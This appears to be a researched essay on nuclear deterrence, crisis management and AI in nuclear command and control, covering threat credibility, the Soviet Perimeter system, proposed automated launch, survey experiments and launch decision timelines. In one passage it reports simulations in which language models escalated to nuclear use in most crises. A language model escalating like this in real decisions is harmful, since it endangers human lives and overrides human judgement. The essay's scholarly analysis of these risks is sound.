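# Nuclear deterrence, human judgement and decision time: the case for crisis management in the age of AI

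## Nuclear deterrence, crisis management and the argument about AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Nine countries possess nuclear weapons, and the greatest powers among them have lived under mutual assured destruction since the late 1950s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes the doctrine: if two opponents both have weapons that would survive a first strike, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation keeps each from launching a large-scale attack.

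Crisis management, a newer and less orderly practice than deterrence, consists of the procedures, communication and restraint that governments use to keep a confrontation from becoming a war neither side wants. Descriptions of deterrence as a balance of weapons tend to leave it out, but several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons now think it should be central to them. They argue that deterrence has always depended on people who could interpret a warning and had time to do so, and that AI puts both the judgement and the time at risk.

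### A threat between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each have 100 nuclear warheads and are quarrelling over an island. A warns B that it will answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack. B's leaders value the gain from attacking at 1 and the loss of their cities at 1,000 (the numbers are invented). If they think the chance of retaliation is above one in a thousand, they should expect to lose more than they gain by attacking. The credibility of A's threat is how likely B thinks A is to carry it out. Because the loss would be so large, B can be deterred even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely.

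Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If B could destroy 90 of A's warheads by surprise but not the ten on submarines at sea, A could still destroy ten cities, so B would gain nothing by attacking. A's threat to use nuclear weapons is less credible when the stake is smaller, such as stopping B from landing troops on the island. B can also retaliate, so A would invite its own destruction by carrying out the threat, and B may not believe it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons why nuclear coercion usually fails, along with the stigma against using nuclear weapons.

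Now suppose B learns to track the submarines. A's leaders know that a first strike could leave them with nothing to retaliate with. This may change little in calm periods, but in a confrontation it gives A a reason to fire while it still can, which gives B a reason to fire even sooner. A and B have lost crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. In *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, Cimbala and Lowther quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that because pre-emption could be the only rational reason to start an all-out war, much depends on what each side thinks the other is about to do.

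A also has to decide when it would respond to an attack. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Riding out an attack means waiting to respond until the attack has landed and A has confirmed it. The policy affects how long A's leaders can think. Decision time is the interval between a warning reaching leaders and the last moment an option is still open, so it differs between options. A can save its land-based missiles from destruction by firing them only before the incoming warheads arrive, but it can wait to use submarines that B cannot find. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may leave mere minutes, while in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks.

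B might also go to war over something A did for defensive reasons. For example, A might send its submarines to sea to protect them, and B might mistake this for the start of an attack. This is inadvertent escalation, in which one state acts on purpose but another sees the action as more threatening than intended. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, distinguishes it from accidental escalation, which begins with a malfunction or another unplanned event, and from deliberate escalation, in which a state knowingly crosses a threshold.

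### How crises became something to manage

The classic definition of a crisis comes from the political scientist Charles Hermann. *Crisis Management* (2014), an encyclopedia article that adapts his scheme, combines three conditions: decision makers face an immediate threat to core values, have little time to act, and did not anticipate the problem. An unexpected missile warning meets all three to an extreme degree. A slow, widely expected build-up of troops may pose as great a threat but still leave time for ordinary deliberation.

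The word "crisis" needed a clearer definition. In 1966 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, counted forty-seven international political crises since 1961. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, complained that analysts used the term for almost anything urgent and so learned little from one case that they could apply to the next. He also insisted that leaders act on the situation as they perceive it, even if an all-knowing observer would see it differently, and this is most of the difficulty with nuclear warnings.

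Crisis management came to be seen as a separate skill after October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Cimbala and Lowther recount that the confrontation ended when President Kennedy gave the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, a way out by publicly promising not to attack Cuba and privately agreeing to remove American Jupiter missiles from NATO countries. Kennedy's officials believed they could teach what they had learned. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*, the National Security Adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told an audience the next spring that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance". In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara* (1986), McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, still described it as both the most dangerous and the most expertly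 handled period of his seven years in office. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963.

Cimbala and Lowther list what crisis management requires. Each side must be able to send signals that reach the other undistorted. Leaders need relief from time pressure, so that nobody escalates in the mistaken belief that time has run out. They cite July 1914, when the rulers of the great powers believed, because of their war plans, that only prompt mobilisation could avert decisive losses. Each side should leave the other a way to back down without losing face. Each also needs an accurate picture of the other's intentions and forces, which is difficult to get because both can change during a crisis.

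Scholars have long disputed how much credit crisis management deserves. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, observed that every US–Soviet confrontation, from Berlin and Korea to the Indian Ocean, had ended without shooting between the two countries' forces. He attributed this mainly to fear of nuclear war, but also to rules of prudence that the superpowers had learned over forty years. He worried that more accurate missiles, based closer to their targets, were cutting warning time, and he asked whether crisis management could withstand the military alerts that each side would feel obliged to order. Nathan (1975), in *The Missile Crisis*, was harsher, arguing that the Cuban crisis became a misleading model from which officials concluded that crises are manageable and even winnable. Hermann had recorded a similar split among scholars of the 1960s. Quincy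 Wright held that frequent crises raise the probability of war, while Charles McClelland held that governments get better at handling them.

### Command, NC3 and the places where AI could enter

Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command from NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), which popular accounts of a president and a button treat as one thing. Nuclear command is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, which covers who decides and through which established line of command. US doctrine calls this work nuclear command and control and divides it into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. NC3 is the set of systems through which leaders receive warnings and advice and give orders. It includes people as well as facilities, equipment and procedures. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3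 systems, and many more networks outside NC3's formal boundary feed into them.

"AI" covers different things here as well. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow the same logic each time and give results that others can replicate, from neural networks, which recognise patterns in data in ways that people find hard to trace. Either kind could enter at five places:

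- Sensing. Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch. US early warning (the satellites, radars and staff that detect and assess launches) is already semi-automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.
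- Assessment. Staff work out what the signals mean. Software can combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a tool of this kind. Detecting a launch does not settle whether it is an attack; for that, Agahi notes, one needs a political and military context that the system may lack.
- Option planning. Advisers lay out possible responses. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes a model that predicts how an adversary would react, as one input among several. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders will get machine-made menus with the more creative ways out missing.
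- Communication. Orders go out to the forces and messages pass between governments. AI can help to defend these networks against intrusion. An adversary can also use it to attack what they carry, for example with what Shanahan describes as faked video or audio of a leader making a statement in a crisis.
- Launch. An automated launch system would order or release nuclear weapons once certain conditions held, with little or no further human choice. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went part of the way.

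Most of the tools at the assessment and planning stages are decision-support systems, which sort information, assess threats or propose options but leave the decision to people. Governments find them attractive. In the confidential dialogues behind *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), experts from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers all saw value in AI for awareness, early detection and decision support, and all stressed human oversight. Chris McGuire, a guest in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, says AI has to be throughout NC3 but should be kept out of the decision to use the weapons. But states mean different things by human control, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out, and nobody has settled how the idea applies to nuclear systems.

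Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear systems, partly because they differ on which systems count as nuclear. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal command procedures, though he thought it almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, though some work was under way on NC3 cybersecurity. In September 2026 Kimball described the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. That same month Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including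 intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. If those areas count, the process is well under way, but secrecy makes it hard to check how far AI has entered command and control itself.

### The argument in five claims

The case for a deliberate layer of crisis management runs as follows.

1. Deterrence works through human judgement. Leaders on one side have to read a threat correctly and weigh its cost; leaders on the other have to decide whether events call for carrying it out.
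2. False alarms and ambiguous moves are unavoidable.
3. Deterrence has absorbed them so far because people had time to doubt them.
4. AI shortens that time, or thins the judgement that people exercise within it.
5. Deterrence therefore needs a crisis-management layer beside it that supplies time and judgement on purpose.

Writers tend to hold some of these claims rather than the whole chain. Zatsepina defends a version of the first and fourth, arguing that deterrence theory expects the prospect of mutual destruction to make rational leaders cautious, and that AI upsets this by adding speed, opacity and bias. The second and third appear in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*. It describes how a bear at a Minnesota base set off alerts during the Cuban missile crisis, and how the wrong alarm sounded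 at a Wisconsin airfield until an officer recognised the mistake. Shanahan and Kimball also argue for the fourth, as does Williams, who asks what human control amounts to if the pace forces people to rely on AI just to keep up.

Dennis Phua comes closest to making the full argument in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore. His example is the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which observers could read as political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. He argues that machines can speed up the detection of such movements far more than the understanding of them, and that a precaution taken before they are understood may itself alarm the other side. He therefore wants procedures that treat an internal alert differently from a visible military move.

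The claim that false alarms are unavoidable is the least disputed. Agahi and others expect AI to make false alarms rarer, but that would not eliminate them. The other claims are all in dispute.

A survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz counts against the first claim. Members of the British public found a Russian nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. If governments react the same way, deterrence depends on the judgement of the side under threat, but perhaps not on that of the side making the threat.

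The evidence for the third claim is thin. Zatsepina points out that the incidents the public knows about, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, may be a fraction of those that occurred. The roundtable's introduction also credits individuals who second-guessed the machines, but if they judged well in a hurry, that would be evidence for the value of judgement and not for the value of time. George's work on stress gives a reason to think that time matters too. When Harry Truman learned that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and only then settled down to deal with the news. George argues that leaders can recover from a bad first reaction if the crisis leaves them enough time.

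The sharpest disagreement is over how AI affects decision time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that AI could give leaders more time by processing warning data faster, but also that using AI to track other countries' forces could make those countries doubt their second-strike capability. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* expects AI mainly to affect how people, helped by machines, think about escalation and bargaining. One half of the fourth claim can also hold without the other. A system might give its users more time by warning them earlier, yet still feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

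Nathan's complaint about Cuba, that officials who believe they can manage crises may be more willing to enter them, applies to the layer itself. Schwartz and Horowitz, with automated threats particularly in mind, call stronger second-strike capabilities the surest protection for a nuclear-armed state. Phua concedes that in some crises delay may carry unacceptable risks. A rival who expects delay might also try to exploit it. The fifth claim therefore depends on the other four being true and on governments being able to build a layer whose benefits outweigh any damage to deterrence.

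## How far a credible nuclear threat depends on human judgement

The dispute over the first claim, that deterrence works through human judgement, is mostly about the people who would have to carry out a threat. A leader who is free to hold fire can stop a war that starts by mistake, but an enemy may also expect that leader not to carry out a threat.

### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

In the earlier example, states A and B are quarrelling over an island. If B lands troops in defiance of A's nuclear threat, A can either lose the island or carry out the threat and lose its cities. B's leaders can work out in advance which A would prefer.

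*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, analyses threats as a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to punish or accept the result. It treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art. Ellsberg argued that threats tend to be implausible because punishing the victim also harms the threatener.

A nuclear threat is harder to make credible when a state makes it on behalf of an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall Charles de Gaulle's question whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The difficulty is smaller, but remains, when a state threatens to avenge a nuclear attack on its own cities. If B destroyed A's cities, destroying B's in return would not bring them back, so a coldly calculating leader would have no reason to do it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear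 Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, cites research on revenge to explain why leaders might do it anyway. B would be rash to assume that A's leaders would hold back.

Nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a homeland, and scholars mostly argue over whether they can do more than that. The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, combined statistics with case studies and found little evidence that nuclear threats help states achieve goals other than self-defence.

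### A risk that neither side controls

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a nuclear threat might work without anyone choosing suicide. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, a later edition). In his example, two mountaineers are roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can credibly risk a fall by edging towards the drop or lifting a foot. This makes it likelier that both will slip, and the other may give in before that happens. History News Network uses a similar story about a cliff to explain that a threat that seemed all-or-nothing can be made in degrees, by varying the probability of disaster.

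In the island quarrel, A might put its forces on alert and send warships in among B's landing craft. A collision or a panicking captain could then start a nuclear war that neither side had ordered. Suppose the island is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, and each would lose 1,000 in a war (again, the numbers are invented). A should then tolerate a risk of war of up to 1 in 1,000, and B a risk of up to 1 in 2,000. If A's moves raise the risk to 1 in 1,500, B should withdraw and A need not. The side that values the island more wins, without either side deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. This is brinkmanship, and it is dangerous because if states use it often enough, a risk of 1 in 1,500 will eventually lead to war.

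All of this depends on how people interpret one another's behaviour. B has to infer from A's actions how much A values the island, and judge whether the warships have come to frighten it or to attack. Johnson quotes Robert Jervis's observation that a leader who expects hostility will find it in ambiguous evidence, but will see the same evidence as harmless if it comes from a friend. Johnson adds that leaders tend to overrate their own control over events and to imagine the adversary as more centrally directed than it is. Both habits hide the risk of accident. B may therefore fail to recognise a threat whose force comes from that risk, and may mistake a captain's blunder for an order from A's leaders.

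A also has to show restraint after sending its signal. B will withdraw only if it thinks withdrawal will end the danger, so A must hold fire while looking ready to shoot, and must take the warships home once the troops have gone. Johnson thinks people already find it hard to signal resolve and restraint together, and he expects machines to make it much harder, because decisions at machine speed leave little room for subtle signals and careful diplomacy.

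As long as someone on A's side can still choose whether to carry out the threat, B has a person to persuade. B can explain an accident, offer a trade or ask for another hour. Kennedy and Khrushchev needed this chance to negotiate in 1962 to reach their bargain over the missiles. But the same chance makes A's threat somewhat less credible, because B may cross the line in the hope of persuading A afterwards not to respond.

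### The case for tying one's hands

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because only the other can now avoid the crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Leaders can partly tie their hands by making public threats that would embarrass them to abandon, keeping weapons on high alert, or letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. But under all of these measures, somebody must still decide to fire.

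Schelling imagined an automated launch system that would go further, a "little black box" that starts a war if the enemy does a specified thing. Johnson explains its appeal: an enemy who knows the box is automatic has less to gain from a drawn-out test of nerves, and nobody need worry that a human will lose heart or have moral doubts at the last moment. But he also points out that nobody can stop the box once it is running, even if the wrong combination of events sets it off. An attacker might also disable it or use false data to trigger it.

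The black box and the cliff edge are different kinds of threat. On the cliff, danger builds while both climbers hold out, and either can step back. With the box, punishment is as certain as its builders can make it, and only the enemy can avoid it. Because real sensors and software fail, the box also adds a risk of war unrelated to how much anyone cares about the island. Schelling, who imagined the box, called instead in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* for a force that could survive an attack and did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed.

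### What the Soviet Union built

The closest real example is Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says it entered service in 1985, with three duty officers deep beneath the Ural Mountains. It did not run continuously; "higher authority" would switch it on if they feared a nuclear attack, according to David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it and is quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*.

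According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Delegating Destruction*, sensors then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Command missiles would then fly high over the country, broadcasting launch codes to any remaining intercontinental missiles. By Beudot's account, those missiles could fire even if their crews were dead.

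Writers disagree about how much choice the people in the bunker had. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous because a human held the final authority to launch. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want an American equivalent, quote Hoffman's description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Perimeter's present condition is also unclear. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, says that it works and "has even been improved", but Warrior Maven notes that he did not explain either claim. Johnson mentions media reports that it now uses AI.

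A doomsday machine can deter only an enemy who knows about it, as the film *Dr. Strangelove* made plain, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Gizmodo therefore suggests that the system may have served mainly to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to rush to launch on an uncertain warning. Lowther and McGiffin think Perimeter served both to deter an American strike on the leadership and to let the leadership ride out an attack. If the restraint theory is even partly right, automating the last step protected human judgement at an earlier one, so more automation does not always mean less judgement. Perimeter's history is also weak evidence on whether automation makes a threat more credible, because for some years the people who might have believed the threat did not know it existed.

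### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could cripple American NC3 before a president, with perhaps six minutes to decide, could respond. They consider three non-automated remedies: building mobile forces that could absorb a surprise attack, adopting a policy of striking first on intelligence that an attack is coming, and placing fast missiles near rivals to push them into arms control. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response from a list the president had approved, and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming threat itself. They also concede that it could not learn from repeated nuclear wars in the way that software learned Go from repeated games.

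Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described how the system might run. Soon after an election, in peacetime, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings quickly and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and would itself authorise the response. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change.

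A president would have picked every response in advance, but software would still have to judge which imagined attack the real one most resembled. Lowther and McGiffin nevertheless say that the design gives AI no decision-making authority. The design moves human judgement to peacetime rehearsals, when a president has plenty of time but very little information about the actual attack. The president cannot know then what the adversary will have said or done in the hour before it, or whether it will look like a mistake.

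At least the switch stays under human control. Moving it during a crisis would visibly increase the shared risk, much as Schelling described, and an adversary could bargain for the president to move it back. The two sides would have to finish bargaining before the sensors reported an attack.

### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so there is no historical evidence on whether it works. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore ran three survey experiments in Britain, registering their hypotheses in advance.

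The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Respondents read one of two versions. In the first, Putin himself would make the final decision. In the second, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. The scenario uses Russia because, unlike the United States, China, the UK and France, it has not made any public commitment to human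 control of nuclear weapons.

The first experiment used 800 members of the public. The second repeated it with about 1,060 others and milder wording, which left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third used the milder wording on 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table shows what changed when a machine would carry out the threat.

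| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

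In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human one. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it whichever version they read. The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make Russia seem more menacing and to raise support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on these attitudes, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Russia pushes them close to their limits. The effects did not vary consistently with how hawkish people were or how much they said they knew about AI.

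The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret because they became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. According to the theory, people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be an easier excuse to give voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The nine-point effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because there were only 117 respondents and they could see exactly what differed between the two versions.

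The MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use at only 39 per cent, even though intelligence agencies in the story had confirmed that the machine was on and would launch by itself. They may have doubted that the machine would work. They may also have assumed that someone in Moscow would override it, which the milder wording did not rule out.

Real governments would have even more room for doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their later summary that no state would hand over its source code to prove it had automated its launch decisions, and that every state hoping to benefit from the threat would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects modest, and note that the threat can work if the target is worried enough that a leader has really given up control, even if it isn't certain.

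On this evidence, removing the threatener's judgement can make a threat somewhat more credible, at least to the British public and in a case of aggression, where nuclear threats are usually least believable. The evidence does not show that automation adds much to the credibility of a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which most people already believe.

### A more credible threat can be a more dangerous one

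The same members of the public who thought an automated threat more believable also thought it more likely to be carried out by mistake. A government therefore has to weigh credible deterrence, where the adversary expects punishment for crossing the line, against safe deterrence, where there is no launch unless the line has been crossed.

A rough calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Let c be the chance that B crosses A's line in a crisis, q the chance that A launches if B does, and e the chance that A launches by mistake if B does not. The total risk of nuclear war is then

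c × q + (1 − c) × e.

A fall in the number of challenges does not by itself show that a threat has made war less likely. Suppose that with a human in charge, B crosses the line in 5 per cent of crises, A launches in 2 per cent of those cases, and mistaken launches occur in 0.1 per cent of the crises in which B does not cross. The risk of war is about 0.2 per cent per crisis. If A then automates, B might be much more frightened and cross in only 1 per cent of crises, but A launches in 60 per cent of those cases, and the rate of mistaken launches rises to 1 per cent. The risk of war is now about 1.6 per cent, roughly eight times higher. These numbers are invented, and others would give different results. A government that cares mainly about the island may also accept the higher risk of war in return for fewer challenges.

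Mistaken launches also weaken the threat. B has a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer, and how much safer depends on the gap between q and e. In the first British experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of deliberate punishment by 12.3 points and of accidental use by slightly more, so the gap hardly changed. If those two answers are comparable, automation gave respondents no stronger reason to back down, yet more of them wanted to. Some may have assumed that backing down would end the crisis and lead to the machine being switched off. If so, a state that wants to use an automated threat would need to persuade its opponent that somebody will switch the machine off, and the threat would again depend on a human choice.

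### The value of breaking the rules

People also reduce the risk of mistakes by ignoring their instructions. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends this in "Salvific User Error", an essay in the strategy journal *Survival* 68.2 (2026). He argues that human doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable, although they look like flaws in a chain of command. The Russian-language outlet RTVI reproduces long passages from the essay.

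His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to tell his superiors. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and he did not report an attack. Chatham House adds that he knew the system was new and relatively untested, and that he later received an official reprimand for breaking protocol. He inferred what an American attack would look like from what it would be for. A launch rule could include a minimum number of missiles, but someone would have to think of that beforehand.

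Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the attack, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that they could have. If the superiors might also have doubted the warning, Petrov was one safeguard among several. His reasoning could have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles at the leadership before the main strike. People can break rules by launching too, and one standard worry about delegating launch authority to officers is that a rogue officer might use it. The case for letting people break the rules is strongest where they can do so only by holding back, and weak where they could also launch.

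Some of Orlando's evidence against machines is out of date. He cites CAPTCHA tests and the inability of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to explain its own reasoning as evidence that AI struggles with unfamiliar situations. His evidence from simulated crises, in which most of the language models studied escalated even from neutral starting points, has a more recent counterpart. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, although the commentary argues that other dangers deserve more attention. These results are a reason not to let a language model choose a response. They are less relevant to a launch system that follows fixed rules, where the danger comes from the rules and the sensors.

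Orlando also concedes that no ban on automated launch can be guaranteed. He thinks this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic will be less likely to attack. He compares it to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains from seeming irrational. But if the suspicion is enough to deter, a government can get much of the benefit without automating launch. RTVI reports his conclusion that putting AI in charge of launch decisions would not make nuclear powers more secure and would expose everyone to catastrophe.

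### When two states mean different things by deterrence

Petrov could ask what the Americans would be trying to do, but that question is harder to answer when the other side has a different idea of deterrence. Zatsepina examines the Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, which is officially translated as "strategic deterrence" but is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening to respond if an enemy attacks. *Sderzhivanie* also includes acting first to limit what an enemy can do. It applies in both peace and war, and combines nuclear forces with conventional missiles, diplomacy and information operations. In its 2024 policy document, Russia also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of any retaliation, whereas Western states tend to prefer transparency.

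Suppose Russia jams satellites and moves missile units during a dispute to hold NATO back. A Western assessment system built on the assumption that a state which only wants to deter will wait and threaten might classify these moves as preparation for an attack. A Russian system built on the assumption of pressure at every stage might make the reverse mistake about a precautionary NATO alert. Each side could escalate inadvertently by relying on its own system's assessment, even though both systems were working as designed. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be exposed to this error because it would match Russian actions to scenarios that Americans had written.

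Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. The error she describes began with Western analysts, who assumed that Russia's low-yield nuclear weapons exist to exploit a gap in the American arsenal, although Russian military doctrine contains no such reasoning. Software trained on those analysts' assumptions would repeat the mistake faster and make it look objective. Some of the scholars she cites recommend using AI to model how a rival thinks instead, but she doubts that this would help much while the nuclear powers distrust one another so deeply. A human analyst can misread Russian doctrine just as badly, but colleagues can challenge the analyst's reading, and the analyst can call a counterpart and ask.

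### Finding where a threat relies on judgement

For any particular nuclear threat, the following questions show where people's judgement comes in and what would be lost by removing it.

- What sets the punishment off? A sensor can detect an explosion. Somebody has to interpret "preparing to attack".
- Who chooses the response, and when? It could be a leader during the crisis, an officer in a bunker after the leaders are dead, or a president who filled in a list years earlier.
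- Why would the target believe the threat? The reason might be the size of the stake, the expectation of revenge, a risk that nobody controls, or a machine. If it is a machine, how would the target know that it exists and is switched on?
- Who can stand the forces down if the target complies, and could the target see them do it?
- Whom can the target talk to, and at what point does talking stop making a difference?
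- Who may disobey the procedure in order to hold back, and what happens to them afterwards? Could the same person also disobey in order to launch?
- Whose idea of deterrence supplied the categories that analysts or software use to read the other side's moves?

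## Working out how much time leaders have, and what false alarms demand of it

The argument's second and third claims are that false alarms are unavoidable, and that deterrence has held despite them because people had time to doubt them. To test these claims, we need to estimate how long leaders have after a warning and how long staff need to find out that a warning is false. Governments keep the exact figures secret, but former officers and outside analysts have published enough to make rough estimates.

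### Thirty minutes from Russia, twelve from the sea

A missile launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Physics determines the flight time for a given launch point and path, but every other figure in the time budget is an estimate of how fast people and machines would work.

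*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a minute-by-minute schedule for a land-based attack. Blair had practised launch on warning about a hundred times as a young officer in charge of Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, works through an attack from the sea with a flight time of 12 minutes. The table gives both schedules in minutes after launch.

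| Step | Land-based missile (Blair's estimates) | Submarine close to shore (Marsh's estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 2 |
| Warning staff make a first assessment | 4 | 2.5 |
| Officials reach the president | 4 to 9 | No time allowed |
| A commander briefs the president on the options | 9 to 10 | No time allowed |
| Radar confirms the attack | 10 to 15 | 5.5 to 9.5, plus half a minute to assess it |
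| The president decides | 10 to 17 | 3 minutes at most, possibly none |
| Officers send the order and crews fire | 17 to 27 | The last 3 to 6 minutes |
| Warheads land | 27 to 30 | 12 |

Blair's schedule gives the president seven minutes. Radar confirmation arrives partway through, so the president might spend most of that time considering an attack that only satellites had detected.

In Marsh's submarine case, the president has at most three minutes to decide, and only if radar picks up the missiles quickly and launching takes no more than three minutes. If either takes longer, no time remains. Blair's figures also leave no time in a 15-minute flight, because ten minutes pass before the president begins to deliberate and another five pass between the decision and the first American missile leaving its silo.

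Estimates for the land-based case differ widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, both report estimates of less than ten minutes, while Marsh's figures imply between 14 and 21. Much of the difference between Marsh's and Blair's estimates comes from what they count. Marsh starts counting the president's time half a minute after the second sensor reports, and sets aside three to six minutes at the end for launching. Blair subtracts the time needed to find and brief the president, and sets aside about ten minutes at the end to get every missile out of its silo. Anyone quoting a figure for decision time should therefore say when the count starts and which option must still be available when it ends.

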